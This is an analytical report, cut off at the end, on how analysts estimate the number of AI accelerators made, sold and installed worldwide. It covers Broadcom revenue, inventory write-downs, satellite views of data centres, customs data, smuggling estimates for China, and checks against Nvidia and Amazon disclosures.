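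Both prices are within Epoch AI's range for the v7, so 800,000 is plausible. The check is not precise enough to rule out 700,000 or 900,000. It also assumes that Broadcom sold TPUs as separate chips, which is no longer always the case.

#### Racks for Anthropic

Broadcom now sells some TPUs in finished racks to Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) describe a two-part deal for a million v7s. Broadcom would sell 400,000 directly to Anthropic in racks worth about $10 billion, and Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google's cloud service.

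The racks cost $25,000 per TPU, about twice the $12,000 price of the chip alone, because they contain a lot of other equipment. Dividing the $10 billion order by the chip price would give 833,000 chips, more than double the true number. ASCII's *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports a further order of $11 billion, also for racks. If the price per TPU was the same, the two orders together cover about 840,000 chips. Dividing their total by the chip price would give 1.75 million.

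The effect on any one quarter depends on how many racks Broadcom delivered and whether it counted them as custom-chip revenue. If $3 billion of the $10.2 billion for July to September came from racks, the count would fall from 850,000 chips to 720,000.

Direct sales also mean that Google's spending no longer covers every TPU. Counting only Google's purchases would miss the 400,000 chips going straight to Anthropic. Adding Anthropic's full million to Google's purchases would count 600,000 chips twice, because Google buys the ones that Anthropic rents.

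#### More customers and more suppliers

Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue is also becoming harder to estimate. HSBC forecast that it would fall to 78% in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in the quarter to early August, along with a new Google TPU called the 8i. Constellation Research reports that shipments of Meta's custom chips were growing.

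Each new design needs its own cost estimate, and margins may differ between customers. If TPUs made up 75% of custom-chip revenue in July to September instead of 85%, TPU revenue would be $9.0 billion and the count, at $12,000 each, would fall to about 750,000. The $1.2 billion difference would still have been spent on accelerators, but analysts have no published price for OpenAI's chip to use in counting them.

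Google has been looking for suppliers besides Broadcom. In June 2026, TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) relayed a research note in which the bank Macquarie said Tan had acknowledged losing part of the TPU work. A count based on Broadcom's revenue will therefore miss some TPUs, and the 800,000 covers only those that Broadcom shipped.

The missing chips might help explain why forecasts for the whole TPU programme are higher. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts of 2026 production had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters add up to about 1.7 million. Even if Broadcom's shipments grew another 65% in the last quarter, the year's total would be only about 3 million. Other suppliers and chips that Broadcom had produced but not yet shipped could account for some of the difference.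 The forecast may also have been too high.

Broadcom increasingly describes future orders by the power they will need. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records an agreement to supply Anthropic with TPU systems totalling five gigawatts from 2027, and a commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI that year. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including surrounding equipment, five gigawatts would be 3.3 million to 5 million TPUs. Later TPU versions may draw more power than the v7, which would lower the count.

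### Turning inventories into chips

Analysts can use the same bills of materials to count chips that a company has made but not sold. Companies value inventory at cost, so analysts don't need to estimate a profit margin, but they still have to work out which products the inventory contains.

#### The H20 write-down

When the US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia cut the book value of its H20 inventory by $1.9 billion. Epoch AI divided this write-down by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. Dividing by the selling price of about $11,400 would have given only 167,000 chips.

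The implied cost is believable because, at that selling price, it gives Nvidia a margin of 72% to 76%, close to its usual 75%. Epoch AI says independent reports also put the number of stranded H20s at 600,000 to 700,000. This match supports the cost model, but it would be weaker evidence if the reports came from analysts who had divided the same write-down by a similar cost.

The timing is harder to establish. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 31% of the stranded chips in March 2025, or about 200,000 in one month. Nvidia was selling only about 120,000 H20s a month at the time. That would put output far above sales just before the restrictions, so Nvidia may have started making the unsold chips earlier than Epoch AI assumes.

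Companies sometimes reverse write-downs. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308Xs in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter after it received licences and sold some of the chips. Adding every chip in the original write-down to AMD's later sales would double-count the ones it sold. Epoch AI avoids this by leaving the MI308Xs sold in the fourth quarter out of its count of shipments.

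#### Nvidia's inventory in January 2026

By January 2026, Nvidia's inventory had reached $21.4 billion. Dividing that by the cost of a B200, which Epoch AI puts at about $6,400, would give 3.3 million accelerators. This far overestimates the number of finished chips, because much of the inventory consisted of parts and unfinished products.

| Type of inventory | Value | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | Memory and other parts |
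| Work in process | $8.8 billion | Dies and partly assembled products |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Completed products awaiting sale |

Some of the inventory was also for other products, such as gaming chips. Epoch AI assumes that data-centre GPUs made up 70% to 80% of it, in line with their share of revenue. The true share could be lower if these GPUs earn higher margins than Nvidia's other products, because they would then make up less of its costs than of its revenue.

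Nvidia's finished goods include the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported. Epoch AI estimates that each cost $3,480 to make, so together they account for about $2.4 billion of the total. At a selling price of $25,000 each, they would have been worth $17.5 billion, twice the value of all Nvidia's finished goods.

That leaves $6.4 billion. Epoch AI assumes that three-quarters of the Blackwells in finished goods were B300s. A B300 has 96 GB more memory than a B200, which at $15 per gigabyte brings its cost to about $7,800. If the whole $6.4 billion was Blackwells, Nvidia had about 850,000 of them. If accelerators, including the H200s, made up only 75% of the value of all finished goods, the number of Blackwells falls to about 560,000. Adding the H200s gives a total of 1.3 million to 1.6 million finished accelerators.

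Unfinished chips need a further adjustment because only part of their cost has been incurred. A pair of Blackwell dies waiting for packaging has cost perhaps $1,000, compared with about $7,500 for a finished chip. Epoch AI estimates that 70% of the chips in process had reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%. If GPUs made up 75% of the value of work in process, dividing that share by the full cost per chip gives about 870,000 chips. Valuing 30% of the chips at only the cost of their dies raises the estimate to about 1.2 million, of which some 830,000 had reached packaging.

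The raw materials included memory for later accelerators but no accelerators themselves. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they held $1.4 billion of unused HBM, enough for about 330,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells its finished Blackwells within about a quarter, so adding these chips to later sales would count most of them twice. To estimate Nvidia's total production to date, an analyst can add the chips sold, the finished chips still in stock and any chips that Nvidia wrote off and never sold. For a single quarter's production, the analyst adds only the change in stock to that quarter's sales.

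For AMD, the method gives a much wider range. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, but these included server CPUs and other products as well as Instinct accelerators. Epoch AI estimates the Instinct share at 15% to 70%, with a central estimate of 40%. The unsold accelerators could therefore be worth between $375 million and $1.75 billion. Even with an exact cost per chip, the high count would be nearly five times the low one.

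## Evidence from data centres, customs records and smuggling cases

Factory and revenue figures can show how many accelerators companies made or sold, but not where the chips are or whether anyone has switched them on. Satellite images, customs records and criminal cases give some of that information. They can't produce a world total, but they can reveal mistakes in estimates of each country's or owner's share.

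### Counting chips at a single site

AI data centres give off so much heat that most need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. They also have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI looks for these features in satellite images, then searches local permits and company statements for details.

The cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

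The next step is to convert power into chips. If $E$ is the IT power (the power available to the computing equipment), $w$ the power that one chip draws and $o$ an allowance for processors, networking and other equipment, then

$$N = \frac{E}{w \times o}$$

For Nvidia's NVL72 racks, $o$ is about 1.74. The table applies the formula to one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, assuming the building contains only Blackwells, each of which draws 1.2 kilowatts and performs as many 8-bit operations as 2.5 H100s.

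| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the whole building | Epoch AI's choice from six estimates of 139–190 MW | 147 MW |
| IT power | 147 MW ÷ 1.4, to remove cooling and other losses | 105 MW |
| Accelerators | 105 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) | 50,000 |
| Computing power | 50,000 × 2.5 | 125,000 H100-equivalents |

In Epoch AI's site data, the Abilene data centre's capacity rose to about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 250,000 in December.

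Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the Abilene building, that would mean a range of 36,000 to 70,000 chips. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the cooling model's result was 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

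Assuming the wrong type of chip adds a further error. If an analyst assumed that the Abilene building held H100s, which draw about 0.7 kilowatts each, they would estimate 86,000 chips from the same power, overestimating the number of chips by 72% and underestimating computing power by 31%. A few owners, such as the company that runs the Colossus sites in Tennessee, have disclosed their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. For most other sites, Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and assigns each company the models it was buying at the time.

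Site counts therefore depend partly on sales estimates, and some estimates of who owns the chips depend on site data. Epoch AI bases its figures for xAI's chips on xAI's data centres, and its Amazon figures partly on Amazon's, including the Project Rainier site in Indiana. To avoid circular reasoning when it works out which chips a site holds, Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of its chip-ownership data that are independent of its site data.

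SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but its conclusions sometimes differ from Epoch AI's. For example, Epoch AI found that the Indiana site would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

### Why known sites don't add up to the world total

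*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that the 13 American sites in the database at its launch in November 2025 held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database's coverage had grown to 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Most of the missing chips are probably in data centres that Epoch AI has not looked for. It prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. There are many sites below 100 megawatts, but they rarely make the news. Permits can be harder to find outside the United States, so coverage there is also thinner.

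The total computing power of the known sites gives a rough minimum for the world total. If it exceeded the total estimated from chip sales, either the sales estimate would be too low or the site estimates too high. Dividing the known computing power by 46% would only reproduce the sales estimate, not give an independent one, because Epoch AI calculates the 46% by comparing its sites with its own database of chip sales.

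Data centre sites also provide the best evidence of when chips start running. Epoch AI's data show no working capacity at Meta's Prometheus site in September 2025 and about 760,000 H100-equivalents by late May 2026. Revenue figures would show when Meta's suppliers sold the chips, but not when Meta could start using them.

### What customs records contain

Customs records cover small buyers as well as large ones, so they can fill some of the gaps in site counts. But countries classify traded goods with a shared system of six-digit product codes, and none is specific to AI accelerators.

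de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve, combine the three codes that they consider most relevant.

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete Nvidia servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Boards that hold several accelerators |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Graphics cards |

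World trade under these codes reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025. That is more than Nvidia's data-centre revenue for all of its fiscal 2026, so most of the trade can't have been new Nvidia accelerators. The codes also cover ordinary servers and parts, and the same components can cross several borders. Mexico, for example, imports parts from Taiwan and assembles them into machines for the United States.

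The United States has a narrower, ten-digit code for GPUs, but the imports recorded under it are still far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on circuit boards. The same thing happens with other chips. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that about $50 billion of American net chip imports are hidden inside other goods.

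Countries also classify the same shipments differently. For July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two. Combining the codes removes this disagreement but brings in more goods unrelated to AI.

Definitions of "AI-related" trade vary so much that analysts can learn little about accelerators from published totals. The three codes made up about 2% of world goods trade in 2025, while the World Trade Organization's list of about 100 products covers roughly 15%. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to identify codes for anything used to build or run AI infrastructure, and found that they made up 23% of US imports.

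Analysts still have to convert the dollar value of a correctly classified shipment into a number of chips. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) places an entire GB300 NVL72 rack under subheading 8471.50, including its processors, cooling and networking equipment. At $3.7 million a rack, $1 billion of imports would be 270 racks, or about 19,500 accelerators. If ordinary servers made up 40% of the value, the count would fall to about 11,700.

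### How much ended up in each country

To estimate what stayed in a country, analysts have to add domestic production and subtract exports. If $M_j$ is the computing power that country $j$ imported, $X_j$ what it exported and $D_j$ what it produced, the amount that stayed there is

$$K_j = M_j - X_j + D_j$$

Import records omit domestic production, such as the chips Huawei sells at home. This gap matters most for China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

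Customs records cannot give a world total. One country's exports are another's imports, so $M$ and $X$ cancel out of the formula when an analyst adds up all countries. That leaves only production, which the analyst has to estimate with the methods in earlier sections.

On 27 October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published estimates that combine customs and production data in this way. They estimated that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The American share is unlikely to be far wrong, since nearly all the largest known sites are in the United States. China's share is harder to check because outsiders can verify so few Chinese sites. For this reason, de Soyres and colleagues treat the Chinese sites in Epoch AI's older database of computing clusters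 as a minimum.

#### Why ownership gives China a smaller share

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5%, based on who owns the chips. It relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and companies that buy smuggled chips are unlikely to disclose them.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggest that smuggling could explain most of the gap. They imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, or 5.5% of the roughly 22 million worldwide. Adding the report's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises the share to 8.5%. The low and high ends of its range give 6.8% and 12.7%.

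Customs records can include some smuggled chips because selling them is legal in China, which gives importers less reason to hide them from Chinese officials. The rest of the gap may come from errors in either estimate or from the different periods they cover.

Ownership and location can also differ for legal chips. Oracle, an American company, owns a site in Batam, Indonesia, with about 84,000 H100-equivalents. An ownership count assigns those chips to an American company, while a customs count assigns them to Indonesia. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the American share of 72% only by coincidence, because some of the five companies' chips are abroad and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

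Neither figure shows who uses the chips. Most leading AI developers rent much of their computing power, and Chinese companies can rent chips that are outside China.

### Estimating what smugglers moved

The smuggling report estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate starts from *diversion*, when chips leave legal supply chains, and the other from *resale* in China. Each smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

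#### Diversion

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and news reports. The cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so are missing and may or may not be in China.

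Epoch AI lowers the chip totals from reported cases to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raises them to account for undetected smuggling. A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the second step. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the others reached China, the total would be 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after a further 20% discount for inaccurate reporting.

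| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone is enough to produce nearly all of that range. Epoch AI based its central estimate of that rate, about 25%, partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

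Researchers disagree about whether the known cases set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled into China. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that they do (*Should We Track AI Chips?*). Epoch AI is more cautious, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the total alleged, because so much smuggling goes undetected.

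#### Resale

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this approach from Grunewald and Fist's work in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips.

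Sales per seller are more uncertain than the number of sellers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It expects only about 82% of the chips to pass through these sellers, so it adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

#### Combining the two

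Epoch AI averages the two estimates because adding them would count most chips twice. It gives more weight to the diversion estimate and gets 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are mostly independent. Some of their evidence overlaps, including five cases, covering about 9,000 chips, that appear on both lists. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips reached China in three months of 2025, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of those came from the Supermicro scheme. But the estimates differ in their largest assumptions, the detection rate and the sales per seller, so their agreement is still some evidence that the total is in the hundreds of thousands.

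Agreement with earlier studies is weaker evidence. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years, but started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

### The Malaysian mismatch

Trade data offer a separate check because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

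If the missing $3.2 billion covered the same mix of servers as the Supermicro case, at the same prices, it would represent about 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. That would be more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. If importers declared twice the original price, the $3.2 billion would represent only about 50,000 chips.

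Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Import values usually include freight and insurance, though these could not explain a sixfold difference. Importing countries also tend to record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. Some of the servers may also not have contained restricted chips.

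Two cases make it more likely that smuggling is a large part of the explanation. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million that the exporter had declared as computer components (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). Such shipments would not appear as servers in Malaysia's export figures. HWSW's *Jelent a Gigabyte* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced Nvidia servers found in Shanghai to a shipment it had sent to Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the buyer and could not explain how the servers reached China.

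A sudden rise in Malaysia's imports is much weaker evidence, because the country was also building large data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Epoch AI's site data show one Malaysian data centre, DayOne Nusajaya, growing from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that expansion alone would have needed about $4.4 billion of servers.

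Smuggling moves chips without changing how many exist. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to a world total based on sales would count them twice, because Nvidia had already recorded the revenue when it sold them to a server maker or cloud company.

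## How the estimates compare with company disclosures and with one another

Companies occasionally disclose how many AI accelerators they have shipped or installed, and those numbers are the best test of outside estimates. The two most useful disclosures came from Nvidia in October 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Amazon's is the fairer test because Epoch AI published its estimate for Amazon's chip before Amazon gave a number, but made its Nvidia estimates after Nvidia's numbers were public.

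### Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwell dies (3 million packages) outside China. For the same period, Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

Epoch AI's estimate is 8% higher than Nvidia's figure for Hopper and 15% lower for Blackwell. These differences nearly cancel out in the total number of chips, which is only 2% lower than Nvidia's. The gap is larger in computing power because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's total is 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below Nvidia's 11.5 million.

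#### The Hopper match

Rounding could explain the whole Hopper gap, since any number from 3.5 million to 4.5 million rounds to 4 million. The revenue figures agree less closely. Nvidia made $100 billion from Hoppers between 2023 and 2025, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). Epoch AI assigns about $126 billion to them, even without networking revenue.

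Nvidia may have rounded its revenue heavily too, or Epoch AI may have counted money from server parts, software or other chips as Hopper revenue. The L40s that Epoch AI leaves out could probably explain only a little of the difference.

If both of Nvidia's figures were exact, the average Hopper brought in $25,000, while Epoch AI's figures imply about $29,300. Epoch AI's revenue figure would then be 26% too high and its price figure 17% too high, and its count would be nearly right only because these errors offset each other.

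Epoch AI also chose its prices partly to fit Nvidia's count. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the error pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to what it was before the fix.

The 8% error therefore doesn't show how accurate the model would have been without Nvidia's help. Dividing Epoch AI's $126 billion by an average price of $25,000 would have given 5 million Hoppers, 25% too many.

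#### The Blackwell gap

Rounding can't explain the gap between Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate and Nvidia's figure of 6 million dies. Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million packages, which contain 5.1 million dies and would round to 5 million. Nvidia must have shipped at least 2.75 million packages for its figure to be right.

Epoch AI's prices may be too high. At its central prices, 2.54 million Blackwells represent about $100 billion of revenue, or $39,000 each. If Nvidia sold 3 million chips for the same revenue, the average price was $33,000, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200 alone. HSBC's lower rack prices, $2.6 million for the GB200 and $3 million for the GB300, would give about 3.2 million chips after the 18% deduction for networking, which is closer to Nvidia's count than Epoch AI's estimate is.

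Nvidia may also have sold more Blackwells outside its NVL72 racks than Epoch AI assumes. Huang said in 2024 that a standalone B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At $30,000, standalone chips would have to make up about a third of all Blackwells for the count to reach 2.75 million, and about two-thirds for it to reach 3 million. The higher share is hard to believe, because systems that pair Blackwells with Grace CPUs brought in about two-thirds of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

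Some of the revenue that Epoch AI assigned to Hoppers may have come from Blackwells. Reassigning about $8 billion to Blackwells would raise their count to 2.75 million and lower the Hopper count to about 4 million, matching Nvidia's rounded figures for both. This is the neatest explanation, but Nvidia's comments on the split between the two generations were fairly specific, leaving limited room for such a mistake.

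Even the scope of Nvidia's figures is slightly unclear. In the transcript of *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Huang first says that they leave out China and Asia, then says only China. If he meant all of Asia, Nvidia had shipped more than 3 million Blackwells outside China, and Epoch AI's estimate was further off.

Nvidia's count also allows a rough check on the packaging method. Most of the Blackwells shipped by late October had entered packaging by the end of August. According to the SemiWiki capacity figures, packagers could process about 387,000 CoWoS wafers from January to August 2025, and Nvidia's 62% share would be 240,000. At 16 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, 3 million Blackwells would need 197,000 wafers. That leaves 43,000, enough for about 1.1 million Hoppers, and the true number was probably higher because Nvidia had packaged its first Blackwells in 2024. The result is believable,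 but Nvidia hasn't said how many Hoppers it packaged in those months, so the check could only have caught a large error.

### Trainium2: 2.5 million or 1.4 million

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon said that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million, so the estimate was almost 80% too high.

Epoch AI started by using satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate the number of chips at each of two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. In October 2025 Amazon said that Project Rainier had nearly 500,000 Trainium2s, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected 1 million by the end of the year (CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*).

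To get from two sites to a total, Epoch AI also had to estimate how much of Amazon's fleet was elsewhere. If $B$ is the number of chips at the two sites, $r$ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s and $a$ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s, then

$$N = \frac{B}{r \times a}$$

After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI published a version of this calculation with the following inputs.

| Input | Central estimate or range | 90% interval |
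|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| Sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | 70–85% | – |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | 60–90% | – |
| All Trainium2s | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

The interval barely includes Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. Epoch AI already knew that figure, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be for an interval published in advance.

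The assumed shares were probably the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI calls its range for Anthropic's share a "rough guess". Using the midpoint of each range gives the two sites 58% of all Trainium2s. If the sites held 1.03 million chips out of a total of 1.4 million, their share would be 74%. With the first estimate of 2.5 million, it would be 41%, if Epoch AI was using similar site counts then.

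The site counts may have been wrong too. A total of 1.4 million chips and the 58% share would put about 810,000 chips at the two sites, well within Epoch AI's intervals. Amazon has confirmed Trainium2s only at the Indiana site, so some of the chips in Mississippi may have been another kind.

Ambiguity in Amazon's statement can't explain the gap. Epoch AI thinks the meaning of "landed" and the exact date of the count could change the year-end total by perhaps 10%. Even if the true number was 1.54 million, the estimate of 2.5 million was 62% too high.

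#### The forecast from packaging

Morgan Stanley came closer with a February 2025 forecast, which used CoWoS allocations to predict that TSMC would produce about 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies that another 275,000 chips were made in 2024. The total is 1.38 million, 2% below Amazon's figure.

The match is partly luck. A chip that enters packaging in late December reaches Amazon around the end of February. Allowing for this eight-week delay lowers the estimate of chips delivered by 5 February to about 1.3 million, which is 7% too low. The forecast was also almost a year old by then, and Morgan Stanley has revised other allocations sharply.

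Still, the packaging method had an advantage here because an allocation covers every Trainium2, wherever Amazon installs it. Morgan Stanley therefore didn't need to guess what share of the chips was at known sites. One case can't establish that packaging forecasts are usually accurate to within a few percent, but it is a good reason to distrust totals extrapolated from a few data centres when no one knows how many chips are elsewhere.

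In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate to about 1.4 million to follow Amazon's disclosure, so the current figure agrees with Amazon's by construction.

### Later numbers from Amazon and Nvidia

In April 2026 Amazon (2026) said that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months and that more than half were Trainiums, which means more than 1.05 million Trainiums. Epoch AI's estimates for the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026 add up to 1.27 million, including a projection of 390,000 for the last quarter.

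This confirms little about the revised estimate, because any number from 1.05 million to nearly 2.1 million would also have fit. But it counts strongly against the original estimate. If Trainium2 deliveries had grown at the same rate and reached 2.5 million by the end of 2025, Amazon would have received about 2.3 million in those four quarters, which is more than all the AI chips it reported, including those from Nvidia.

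The April figure also mixes two chip generations, since Amazon says Trainium3 began shipping at the start of 2026. Analysts therefore can't use the figure to work out a new total for Trainium2.

In October 2026 Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million a year. Before using the figure, an analyst would need to know which chips Jassy was counting. The rate had hardly changed since April if he meant every maker's chips, but it may have roughly doubled if he meant only Trainiums.

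Nvidia's later disclosures are harder to convert into chip counts. In February 2026 Nvidia said that customers had deployed nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell infrastructure. At 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, including processors and networking, nine gigawatts would be about 4.3 million Blackwells. If the nine gigawatts also include cooling and other losses, as in the Abilene example, the count would be about 3.1 million.

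Nvidia probably sold about 1.2 million Blackwells in the quarter to January. Adding those to Epoch AI's October total gives 3.7 million, and adding them to Nvidia's gives 4.2 million. Both totals are plausible, especially as customers would not yet have installed every chip they had bought. The power figure therefore doesn't show which October total was more accurate.

A stronger test may come at the end of 2026. In an October 2025 presentation, Nvidia forecast 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by then, or 10 million packages, CRN reported. Adding the later revenue-based estimates to the 3 million Blackwells already shipped gives 8.8 million to 9.5 million packages by late October 2026. At that pace, Nvidia would pass 10 million by the end of the year. But the company's next update, in March 2026, was in dollars. Huang expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027, according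 to Nvidia (2026).

### Working backwards from sales to wafers

For chips that no company has counted in public, analysts can at least check whether enough parts existed to make them. Epoch AI does this by converting its sales estimates into CoWoS wafers. Rearranging the capacity formula gives the number of wafers needed:

$$W = \frac{N}{P \times y_p}$$

One million Blackwells, for instance, need about 66,000 wafers at 16 packages per wafer and a 95% yield.

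Epoch AI first moves sales back in time, putting two-thirds of each quarter's chips in the quarter before. If $S_t$ is the number sold in quarter $t$, the number that entered packaging in that quarter is

$$N_t = \tfrac{1}{3} S_t + \tfrac{2}{3} S_{t+1}$$

On this basis, an estimated 1.21 million Trainium2 chips entered packaging in 2025, compared with an estimated 1.09 million delivered. The packaging total depends partly on the projection for early 2026, to which Epoch AI gives a margin of 30% either way. Changing the projection by 30% changes the 2025 packaging total by about 6%.

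Unsold chips also have to be added back. Making the stranded H20s and the 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory would have taken about 50,000 wafers, some of them in late 2024.

The table compares Epoch AI's results with those of JP Morgan, which counts Broadcom's wafers rather than Google's.

| | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | −3% |
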